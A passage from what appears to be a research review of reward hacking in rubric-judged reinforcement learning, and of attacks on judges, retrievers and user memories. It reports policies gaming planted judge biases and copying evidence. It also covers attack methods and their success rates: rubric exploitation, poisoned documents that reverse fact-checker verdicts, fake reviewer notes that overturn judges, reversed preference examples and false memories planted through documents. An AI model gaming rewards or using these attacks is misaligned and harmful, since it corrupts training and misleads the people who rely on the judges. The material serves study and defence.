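They planted four preferences: for particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed output format. They tested each on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its onset to the first step at which the gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature had both passed a threshold. Because the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations and used the step that came up most often.

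| Planted preference | Onset, instruction following | Onset, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | step 116 | step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | no hacking | step 68 |
| Fixed format | step 301 | no hacking |
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 |

To explain the timing, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio for each feature over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The ratio is above 1 if the feature is more common in answers that do the task well and below 1 if it is more common in poor ones. Self-praise had the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, and the latest onsets. Features with ratios near or above 1 mostly had early onsets. A likely reason is that ordinary training for quality also spreads features that tend to accompany it, so the policy soon produces them often enough for the bonus to reinforce them. The pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus,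 but it rests on only three hacked runs per dataset.

After onset, most of the features spread quickly. The fixed format spread more slowly, and Qwen3-4B could produce it only 66% of the time even when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the others. A policy's limited skill can therefore slow the hacking, but developers who train more capable models can't rely on this.

The bias also damaged the policy. Training with the clean judge raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Some of the damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a model compares answers. The self-praising policy from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5 there, and the cleanly trained one scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the planted biases. A developer who uses a second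 judge to check for gaming needs one without the first judge's biases.

### Telling when to stop training

An ordinary training run has no clean score to show when quality starts to fall. The training judge's score doesn't show this either. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it peaked at or near the end, even in runs where quality had already begun to fall. Running a panel of frontier models throughout training would reveal the decline, but it is expensive.

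Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalisation gap. It relies on a policy writing much better answers when it can see the rubric. Judged by the panel, even the untrained model scored 75% in medicine with the rubric in its instructions and 25% without it. If training works, the policy should learn to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

To measure how close it has come, the researchers show the policy the rubric and sample ten answers to each of 300 requests. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with the rubric hidden and with it shown:

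Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | request) − ℓ(answer | request, rubric)]

ℓ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). Δ is normally negative because the policy wrote these answers given the rubric and assigns them lower probability without it. As Δ approaches zero, the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it.

Δ rose until the middle of training and then stalled or fell under the weak judges, but kept rising to the end under the strong ones. Within each run it correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three policy sizes, stopping at the peak of Δ would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the peak of the training judge's score. Δ was therefore an accurate stopping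 signal, but using it would have improved the panel score only slightly in these runs.

Δ also cannot reveal a problem that the rubric does not cover, because the policy's target is the answer it would write if given the rubric.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that detects reward hacking by reading the training logs. It can see the requests, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean score or the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned, and narrows down when the shortcut began to spread. The best version detected hacking in all six hacked runs, and its estimate of the onset was off by an average of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also detected all six, with average errors of between 33 and 70 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six, probably because self-praise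 in a single answer looks unremarkable until it is found in every answer. All the runs in this comparison contained hacking, so it does not measure the agent's false alarm rate.

### What the rubric leaves out

The second part of Mahmoud and colleagues' study concerns missing criteria. They compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original, untrained model on 500 requests. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on about 86% of requests when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on roughly four out of five when they judged the same answers without it.

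The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The trained policy gained only on completeness, by 1.07 points. It lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness, and its overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify almost 13,000 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style. Only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should mention but not every way an answer might be wrong, padded or irrelevant. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that reward containing something,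 but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those that reward being correct or avoiding something.

The researchers also followed individual requests through training. When an answer met more of the criteria that reward content, it tended to make more false claims, but the proportion of its claims that were false did not rise. The policy seems to have made more claims overall, both true and false. These are correlations, and the researchers did not retrain a policy on more balanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

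The judges without the rubric were not neutral either. They were told to rate conciseness, pay special attention to factual errors, and score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. That last instruction closely describes the trained policy's weakness, so the instructions may have enlarged the preference for the original. All the graders were models, and a patient or doctor might value completeness more. On HealthBench, where correctness and avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, the policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. The direction of the reversal is probably right, but its size depends on what the judges without the rubric were told to value.

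A stronger judge helps here too but does not solve the problem. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons against the original.

### Rubrics that reward false certainty

Some questions have no supportable answer, and a rubric may fail to reward an answer that admits this. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 169 such tasks, each of which requires a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support. One task requires a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials and give no such probability. A rubric written by one of Anthropic's Sonnet models gave full marks on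 one criterion for the figure 0.0%, as if a lack of evidence proved a lack of effect. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

The benchmark tests generators by attacking their rubrics. A generator writes a rubric from the question and documents, without any hint that the task is impossible. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one. Finally a checker, again Opus 5, compares the attacking answer with the task's certificate, which states what an honest answer must acknowledge and may not claim. The rubric counts as exploited if

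score(attack) ≥ score(honest answer), and the attack violates the certificate.

On the 150 tasks that all eleven generators faced, the attacker exploited 8% of the rubrics written by the best generator, Claude Opus 5, and 26% of those written by the worst, GPT-5.4-mini. On a harder set of 45 tasks, adding a sentence that told the generator to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for all three generators tested, but the attacker still succeeded on 22% to 49% of the tasks. The attacker never exploited the rubrics built directly from the certificates for the same 45 tasks, so better rubrics are possible, although this result is partly circular because the checker used the same certificates.

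These rates depend heavily on how the researchers measured them. In one test, they kept the same 45 rubrics by Claude Opus 5, attacking answers and scores, and changed only the model that checked for violations. The exploitation rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. All three figures come from the harder tasks, so they can't be compared with the 8% for the same generator on the full set.

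Both of the other checkers also flagged all 15 cases that Opus 5 flagged, so the disagreement is largely about how strictly to read the certificates. A little evidence supports the lower figure. One of the benchmark's authors rated 40 answers without seeing Opus 5's verdicts and agreed with it on 38. But that is a single rater, and the 40 answers were not the ones in this test.

The average failure rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Three Claude generators failed on 52% to 60% of the tasks with insufficient evidence and on none of those with a false premise. Chance also affects the results. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 harder tasks, and on 27 of those tasks the attacker exploited some of the rubrics but not others.

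A headline rate therefore describes one combination of tasks, attacker, judge, checker and rubric draft, so a developer can't treat "8%" as the chance that a rubric will fail in their own system. Comparisons within one setup are more useful, though Qin and colleagues claim only a difference between broad tiers of generator, not a precise ranking. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rates would also change with a different panel, so the contrast between their weak and strong judges is more informative than either rate alone.

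In real training, nobody instructs the policy to deceive the judge. Qin and colleagues ran a small test without an attacker, in which a model that never saw the rubric wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard tasks. Thirteen of the tasks had at least one honest answer, and on all 13 the highest-scoring answer was honest. In this test, the rubrics were good enough to pick among a few ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning applies much stronger selection pressure over thousands of steps, and the study did not train a policy on these rubrics.

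### Three ways to make criteria harder to game

Researchers have tried changing the criteria during training, repairing them before training begins, and drawing them from several viewpoints. Others train the generator alongside the policy, as a later section describes.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric as written but ignore a random part of it at each training step. Suppose a policy learns to open every answer with a tidy summary, which satisfies the criterion "well organised" whatever the rest contains. A fixed rubric rewards this shortcut at every step. If the criterion counts only half the time, the shortcut earns reward less reliably, which strengthens the incentive to meet the other criteria. Within a step, the method scores all answers to the same request with the same reduced rubric, because GRPO compares those answers with one another.

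On average, dropping a fraction f of the criteria multiplies an answer's lead over its group by 1 − f, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this. What remains is noise, with a variance proportional to

f(1 − f) · Σ w² d²

where d is the gap between the judge's verdict on one criterion for this answer and the group's average verdict. Ten small leads of 1 give a sum of 10, while a single lead of 10 gives 100. The noise is therefore greatest for answers that owe their lead to one heavily weighted criterion, which is typical of a shortcut. The paper presents this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

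The experiments used Qwen3 policies of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, also graded the policy on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest policy's science score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it ended near 53%. Dropout raised the average score over the last 200 steps by 7.0 points in science and 2.0 in medicine. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse in medicine than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

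Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. The peak scores were close with and without it, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain much less from dropout. The results are also noisy. The largest medical gain, 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter policy, came from a run that scored 26.2%. A second run with the same settings scored 23.1%, no better than the 23.2% without dropout. The science results are more convincing, because dropout helped at all three model sizes and at both drop rates tested.

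Rubrics often state the same requirement twice, which weakens dropout. If each copy has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear on only a quarter of the steps. Dropping them together removes the requirement on half the steps. This variant scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain depends on the poor repeat run. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. It may concentrate the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

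Dropout can't add a missing criterion. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for missing and vague criteria before training starts. It tests a draft rubric with deliberately flawed answers and revises the rubric when one of them earns full marks. Other models confirm that the flaw is real and that the revision catches it without damaging the rest of the rubric. In the paper's example, a draft rubric for a question about the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia.

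On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when a model described possible flaws instead of testing with complete answers. The repaired rubrics were barely longer, so the improvement came from better criteria, not more of them. The size of the improvement depended on which model wrote the rubrics. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1, which wrote better rubrics to begin with.

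The researchers then used the rubrics to train three policies and scored each on five measures. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, sometimes by a few tenths of a point. The researchers did not track wrong credit or missing qualities during training, so the evidence about gaming is indirect: its policies kept their lead when the benchmarks corrected for length and formatting, which are common shortcuts. The method needs many model calls for each rubric, and mistakes by the model that confirms flaws can end up in the rubric.

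Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, argue that rubrics miss criteria because one generic evaluator is asked to write the whole rubric. Their method prompts a model to write criteria in five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist) and pools the results. In one example, a user requests an analysis of every company listed on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The generic evaluator's rubric rewarded an answer for listing them all, while the pooled rubric rewarded it for admitting that this is impractical and setting a narrower scope.

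A pooled rubric is also longer, and length alone could explain the improvement. To test this, Fu and colleagues ran the generic evaluator five times and pooled its criteria. With Qwen2.5-3B as both generator and judge, this rubric reached 45.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 55.1% for the five roles. In training, a policy rewarded with the five-role rubrics scored 63.7 on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, and 32.1 on the hard part of HealthBench. The best rival rubrics gave 62.0 and 28.7. The five roles are the same for every request, so the rubric can still miss a viewpoint outside them.

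The method removes only exact duplicates because Fu and colleagues treat agreement between roles as a sign that a requirement is important. The dropout results suggest a drawback, since near-duplicates can let a policy continue to gain reward from a shortcut. Neither study tested the two methods together.

The published results don't show which remedy is best. The RubricArmor and multi-role studies both trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 requests from the same collection of chats and tested it on BiGGen Bench, but their scores after training aren't comparable because the untrained model scored 63.2 in one study and 57.8 in the other. The remedies also address different faults. Repair and multiple roles fill gaps in the rubric, while dropout makes the existing criteria harder to exploit. None of them makes the judge more accurate. The best-supported fix for wrong credit is still a stronger judge,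 which reduced the number of cases about sevenfold in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs.

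## Retrievers: planted evidence and altered examples

A judge with a good rubric can still get the facts wrong, so a retriever can give it documents to check the answer against. The retriever can also supply examples of past preferences for the judge to imitate, each with a request and two answers, the better one marked. A false document gives the judge wrong facts, and an altered example misleads it about what people want.

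Different people can write to the two stores. Documents often come from the open web, and the search company's ranking determines which of them reach the judge. Example preferences usually come from annotators, users' ratings or public datasets, and the developer's staff choose which ones to use, so only an insider, a supplier or a user whose ratings the system keeps can alter them. Some retrievers also search a single user's history, which the next section covers.

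### A reward that depends on retrieved pages

Chen and colleagues' web-based reward gives an answer 1 if it contradicts none of the retrieved passages and 0 otherwise. Suppose one passage makes a false claim about a drug's side effects. An answer that gives the true side effects contradicts that passage, and an answer that repeats the false claim contradicts the accurate passages, so both score 0. An answer that avoids the subject scores 1. A judge that applied the rule literally would therefore train the policy to say nothing about side effects. The policy would learn the false claim only if the accurate passages were missing or the judge disregarded them. Nobody has tested this, and a good judge might discount the false passage.

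If no answer in the group avoids the subject, they all score 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from the request. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem that arises without an attacker. For GRPO rewards, they used four models that check medical claims against retrieved evidence. Whether a checker gave the policy anything to learn from depended on how much its verdicts varied during training, not on its accuracy on held-out data. A developer who picks a checker by accuracy alone can miss this problem.

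VeriScore, an alternative to the all-or-nothing rule, splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the two as representative rewards for factual accuracy. Its VeriScore reward also includes terms for detail and relevance, to stop a policy from scoring well with a very short answer that makes only a few safe claims. Chen and colleagues argue that partial credit is easier to game because a policy can raise its score by changing its style. In their tests, the score on AlpacaEval, which measures general answer quality, fell by 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% with VeriScore. However, the all-or-nothing reward may be more vulnerable to poisoning. If a planted page contradicts one of an answer's twenty claims, the answer loses a twentieth of its factual score under partial credit, but all of it under the all-or-nothing rule.

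Chen and colleagues stored their pages before training began, so a page published later cannot affect the reward, and staff can inspect the store. But a bad page already in the store stays there for the whole run. Chen and colleagues built the store for speed, and its value as a defence is untested.

Other developers train a reward model specifically to judge answers drawn from retrieved text. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models trained on general preferences struggle with this task, which includes recognising when a policy should refuse because the documents don't contain the answer.

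### What false documents do to fact-checkers

No published study has poisoned the documents used to compute a reward and then trained a policy on that reward. The closest evidence comes from automated fact-checkers, which also compare a statement with retrieved pages but produce a verdict for readers rather than a reward for training.

*GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how verdicts change as the share of false evidence grows. Its benchmark has 638 claims on subjects such as politics, medicine and history. For each claim, a checker read three documents, after the researchers had replaced none, one, two or all three with false evidence. The checker then chose one of six labels, which ranged from "true" to "false" and included "uncertain". Only an exact match with the human-verified label counted as correct.

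The experiments covered two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4, each with four methods of checking claims. In one method, the model gave a verdict directly. In the others, it built arguments for and against the claim (RAFTS), checked the claim's facts one by one (SAFE) or assessed the evidence in several stages (STEEL). The table gives the average accuracy over the eight combinations.

| Planted text | None | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | All 3 |
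|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine documents with altered facts | 51% | 28% | 21% | 9% |
| Documents written to support a chosen wrong verdict | 51% | 32% | 28% | 12% |
| Fluent misleading passages | 51% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| Text containing instructions to the checker | 51% | 41% | 33% | 15% |

One false document in three was enough to do serious damage. Altered facts did the most harm, probably because the rest of the document was genuine and looked genuine. The exact-match rule exaggerates the losses somewhat, since it counts a checker's shift from "true" to "mostly true" as an error. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, one altered document lowered the average score from 82 to 66, and three lowered it to 35.

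No method withstood every attack. STEEL resisted planted instructions well. With GPT-5.4, its accuracy was 53.9% on clean evidence, 53.3% with two documents containing planted instructions and 42.8% with three. But two documents with altered facts cut its accuracy to 17.1%, so a defence that spots instructions in the evidence may still fail against false facts.

More elaborate checking did not help with altered facts either. With one altered document, the direct method was the most accurate for both models, at about 39%, and the cheapest. The accuracy of RAFTS fell to 9.2% with GPT-5.4 but only to 31.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the choice of model can matter as much as the method. A developer who adds steps to a judge should test that combination of method and model on poisoned evidence, because results on clean evidence don't predict such a drop.

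Wang and colleagues gave the documents directly to the checker, but in practice a planted document must first appear in the search results. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) included that step in attacks on two systems, DEFAME and InFact, which break a claim into parts and search for evidence on each. The attacker can submit claims to the system, read its replies and add text to the store it searches, but knows nothing about its internal design. Both the attack and the fact-checkers used GPT-4o-mini.

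The researchers used only claims that each system had judged correctly before the attack, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. The store for each claim held about 823 honest texts on average, and at a poisoning rate of 1% the attacker added about eight. These additions reversed the verdict, from supported to refuted or the other way round, on 42.4% of claims for DEFAME and 46.0% for InFact. The systems gave a wrong verdict of any kind on 55.8% and 65.3% of claims, respectively.

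Planted texts can be a small share of the store and still make up a large share of the evidence the judge receives. At the 1% rate, they made up 65% of the evidence that DEFAME retrieved and 25% of what InFact retrieved. Knowing that 99% of a store is sound therefore tells a developer little about the evidence behind any one verdict. Raising the rate to 8% increased the reversals only modestly, to 63.6% and 59.9%.

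He and colleagues tested three defences at the 1% rate:

| Defence | DEFAME verdicts reversed | InFact verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 46.0% |
| Rewording the claim before checking it | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| Filtering out texts that closely resemble each other | 26.0% | 26.6% |

The filter relies on planted texts often being more alike than honest ones. It was the best of the three defences, but about a quarter of verdicts were still reversed, and it could remove honest pages that report the same fact in similar words. The third defence looked for unnatural wording by measuring how improbable the text was under a language model. It offered little protection because the scores of planted and honest texts overlapped heavily.

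### What carries over to a reward model

In the fact-checking benchmark, the direct method lost 12 to 14 points of accuracy when one of its three documents had altered facts. Chen and colleagues' judge, Qwen3-32B, should have the same basic weakness, because it compares the whole answer with the retrieved passages in one step, much as the direct method does.

The attack success rates apply less well to reward models. Fact-checkers publish explanations with their verdicts, and the Fact2Fiction attack exploited those explanations. When He and colleagues removed one of the ways it used them, the reversal rate for InFact fell from 46.0% to 33.6%. Only the developer normally sees a reward model's verdicts during training. The Fact2Fiction attacker also chose the claims in advance, whereas an outsider would have to guess which requests a developer will train on. Guessing may be easier than it sounds,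 because developers often use public data, as Chen and colleagues did.

The poisoning rates are not comparable either. Chen and colleagues used a store of at most ten pages per request, which can't be 1% poisoned because a single bad page makes up at least a tenth of it. Because He and colleagues inserted their texts directly into stored search results, their figures leave out the work of getting a page ranked by a search engine.

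The largest gap in the evidence is whether wrong verdicts change the policy. GRPO compares answers to the same request, so a false document affects training only if it changes the answers' scores relative to each other. If it does, the same error recurs each time that request comes up. Fact-checking studies count each verdict once, so they cannot show how such errors build up or cancel out.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

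One possible remedy is to let the judge gather its own evidence instead of relying on a retriever. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect the files an AI agent had left behind. Separate automatic checks determined whether the agent had completed its task.

The researchers ran each case three times and took the majority verdict. They then repeated the three runs with a one-sentence note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note contained no evidence. Across four judges and five datasets, it overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location but still failed the agent.

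Brown and colleagues present the note as a way to measure confirmation bias, not as an attack. In real systems, similar text can come from a human reviewer or a cheaper model that screens the work first. A retriever that fetches earlier verdicts could also supply it, though the study did not test retrieved notes. The note had roughly half the effect when it appeared partway through the record of the agent's work instead of in the judge's instructions. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

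In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two judges from Anthropic's Claude family checked properly and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped early or invented support for the note. The Claude judges were somewhat more likely to defer to the note when they had investigated longer. That correlation is weak, and hard cases might both take longer and be easier to overturn, but it gives no reason to expect that more investigation would solve the problem.

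On four of the five datasets, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success. A training reward built on such a judge would therefore withhold credit from good work more often than it would give credit to bad work. The exception was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs with tests that the judge could run.

Brown and colleagues tried four defences with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted harmful reversals, where the note overturned a correct verdict, and helpful ones, where it corrected a wrong verdict.

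| Defence | Harmful reversals | Helpful reversals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requiring specific evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The single line worked best, and its drawback is smaller than the table suggests. Suppose the judge is right 80 times in 100 without a note. With no defence, the note would spoil about 14 correct verdicts and repair 6 wrong ones, leaving about 72 correct. With the extra line, it would spoil 4 and repair 2, leaving about 78. Only about a third of the helpful reversals came from better investigation. But the researchers wrote the line knowing what kind of note the judge would face, so it would probably do less well against a kind they hadn't anticipated.

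### Policies that copy the evidence

A reward based on documents can fail even when all the documents are genuine. Many policies also read retrieved text before answering, and developers want the answers to stay faithful to it. If the reward measures faithfulness by how closely the answer matches the text, the policy can score well by copying.

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026), the reward was a set of easily computed measures of word overlap, used as a proxy for the qualities that judges score in such answers. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the trained policies averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model, counting only answers that the policy stated itself. Much of the loss came from policies copying passages instead of answering. When a policy answered first and copied afterwards, the answer remained but was cluttered by the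 copied text. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74).

A judge without a reference answer would rate the copied text as highly faithful, which in a sense it is. One common faithfulness score also failed to return a result for 28% to 41% of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% for the untrained model. The average therefore left out many of the answers that most needed checking. Developers should check how many answers received a score as well as the average.

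A penalty for bad formatting, intended as a fix, made the copying worse. Nagori tested the penalty and a cleaning step, separately and together, in six matched sets of runs. The penalty raised the copying rate to 0.99, while the rate with cleaning alone was 0.27. The penalty was a common defense against gaming, so a developer might well have added it without measuring copying again.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found the same behaviour with a reward for faithfulness in longer answers. GRPO training raised the copied share of Qwen3.5-9B's answers from 38.8% to 72.8% and shortened the answers from 74 words to 14. A KL penalty, which holds the policy close to its starting point, kept copying at the original level, but refusals more than doubled and the remaining answers became shorter and emptier. A direct penalty for copying made the policy decline most questions.

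The paper traces part of the problem to GRPO, which gives every word of an answer the same credit. Training therefore reinforces copied sentences in high-scoring answers and discourages well-supported sentences in low-scoring ones. The paper's own method assigns credit to the sentences that the policy wrote itself. Two model judges preferred the resulting answers to those from every other training method, but rated them about the same as the untrained model's.

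Chen and colleagues' design largely avoids copying, because only the judge reads the retrieved pages and the policy answers from memory. The policy could still game the reward by saying less, but they report that their policies kept nearly the same number of correct claims in long answers while making far fewer false ones, so this shortcut did not dominate in those runs. The design doesn't suit products meant to answer from retrieved documents, because the policy has to read the pages.

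### Examples that set the standard

Retrieved examples work differently, because they change which answers the reward model prefers. The method in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* is called in-context reward modelling, or ICRM. The model reads a set of past preferences, C, and infers from them what to reward, while its weights stay fixed. It gives each new answer a utility u, and its mean preference for answer y₁ over y₂ is

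μ = σ(u(x, y₁, C) − u(x, y₂, C))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the examples added to the input. If one set of examples gives the two answers utilities of 2 and 1, μ is 0.73, but it falls to 0.27 if another set gives the same answers utilities of 1 and 2. The model also uses the examples to estimate how much confidence to place in μ.

ICRM scored 60.5% on RM-Bench with one example and 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data scored about the same (70.2%), so ICRM's benefit is flexibility more than accuracy. When there were few examples, the results also depended heavily on which ones were chosen. In the safety category, the standard deviation of scores over four random draws was 15.4 points with one example and 0.5 with 64.

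The researchers then reversed a share of the examples, from none to all in steps of 10%, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The examples came from a safety dataset, and the test pairs were moral dilemmas. For each share r, they measured how often the model followed the reversed preference, p(r), and averaged the difference:

calibration error = average of |p(r) − r| over the eleven shares

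The error was 0.099 with 8 examples and 0.076 with 64. This means that when 30% of the examples favoured the worse answer, the model also favoured it on very roughly 30% of the test pairs. In a separate test on safety and helpfulness data with every example reversed, the model followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time, even when this meant favouring harmful or dishonest answers.

This experiment tested a design goal and involved no attack. The researchers wanted a model that follows whatever mixture of preferences it receives, because people disagree. But the model would respond to altered examples in the same way. A judge that always sided with the majority of its examples would resist a minority of bad ones, yet its calibration error would be about 0.2, more than double ICRM's. A model scores better on this measure by giving weight to the minority, so a good score doesn't show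 that it is robust.

The same goes for ICRM's built-in safeguard, a KL penalty that stops the model from becoming too certain of a preference. With 32 examples, the penalty lowered the calibration error from 0.25 to 0.10 on one safety dataset. But it also makes the model follow the examples more closely.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a much simpler model in which the effect of each example is visible:

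P(y₁ preferred) = σ((1/N) · Σ zₗ · kₗ)

Here N is the number of examples, zₗ is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the person preferred in example l, and kₗ measures how closely that example resembles the new comparison. Reversing a label flips the sign of its term, so reversing a share r of the labels at random shrinks the average to about 1 − 2r of its original size. For example, if the honest average is 2, the probability is 0.88. Reversing 30% of the labels lowers the average to 0.8 and the probability to 0.69, and the preference changes direction only when more than half are reversed. This assumes random reversals, which may describe honest labelling errors, but an attacker can choose which labels to reverse. ICRM also followed a minority of reversed labels more readily than this formula suggests.

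Adding more honest examples dilutes a fixed number of bad ones, but it doesn't guarantee recovering the right preference. Sun and colleagues prove that in their model even unlimited examples can fail to recover a new person's preferences if the labels record only which answer was chosen. Adding the time people took to choose solves this, because it shows how strong each preference was. They propose response times for adapting to new people, not for defending against tampering.

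Researchers have already trained a small policy on mathematics using rewards from ICRM, which they gave eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 37.2% to 53.8%, compared with 50.4% for a policy rewarded by checking the final answer. No study has altered such examples and measured what the policy learns. Staff can check eight examples by hand, but a retriever that picks new ones from a large store for every request would need an automatic check, and none has been tested for this purpose.

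## User profiles: false memories and strategic reports

A retriever can also search a user's history so that the judge scores an answer by what that person wants. The resulting profile can be wrong because an outsider may plant a false entry without the user's knowledge, or because the user may misstate their own preferences to get a better result.

### From history to score

*Personalized RewardBench* builds a person's profile from ten relevant items, which a retriever picks from the questions and background they have posted before. A reward model must then choose between two answers to a new question, one written by a language model to meet that person's criteria and the other to avoid them.

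With no profile, Gemini-3-Flash, the best of the 17 off-the-shelf reward models, chose the correct answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Given the profile and the person's true criteria, it scored 98% to 99%. Part of its success without a profile came from the fact that answers that fit a person's criteria also tended to be better in general. Human raters scored the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for overall helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the correct ones.

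The researchers think a raw profile lowers accuracy because ordinary reward models learn only from requests and answers, and a user's old questions are only weak evidence of what they want from a new one. They trained a separate model, the planner, to read the question and the history and write a list of criteria for the judge. This recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without a profile.

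Training the reward model to read profiles had mixed results. Across five training methods and three subjects, the profile helped in 12 of 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter model but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. Since even a true profile can make scores worse, a test of false profiles should compare them with both true profiles and no profile.

A profile can also affect the score without being turned into text. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) infers a persona from each of a user's past choices, encodes it as a list of numbers and replaces that list with the closest entry in a codebook that all users share. One version turns the result into a written description for a judge, and the other feeds it directly into a model that outputs a score.

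A false entry is easier to find in a stored memory, which a person can read, than in a list of numbers. A planner's criteria are also readable, but they don't show which entry they came from. Training updates a shared codebook with everyone's feedback, so one user's false choices could slightly change the entries that describe other people.

### Writing, retrieving and using a false memory

Many assistants now store facts about their users between conversations, and a judge could read the same records. For a false record to change a score, the system must store it, retrieve it for a later request and act on it. Several studies have measured these steps in assistants and software agents, but not in reward models.

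*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack meant to make an assistant store a false fact about its user. The attacker controls a document that the user asks the assistant to read, but cannot see or edit the assistant's memory and takes no part in later conversations. The researchers paired documents with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 concerned preferences, beliefs or ways of talking, much like the contents of a user profile, and 200 concerned how an agent should carry out tasks.

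The table shows the results for the first group. Some assistants manage their own memory, while others leave it to a separate program, so the researchers tested both designs.

| Model | Stored by the assistant | Stored by a separate program | Retrieved for a related request | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 94% | 42% |
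| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 95% | 85% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 91% | 78% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 91% | 69% |

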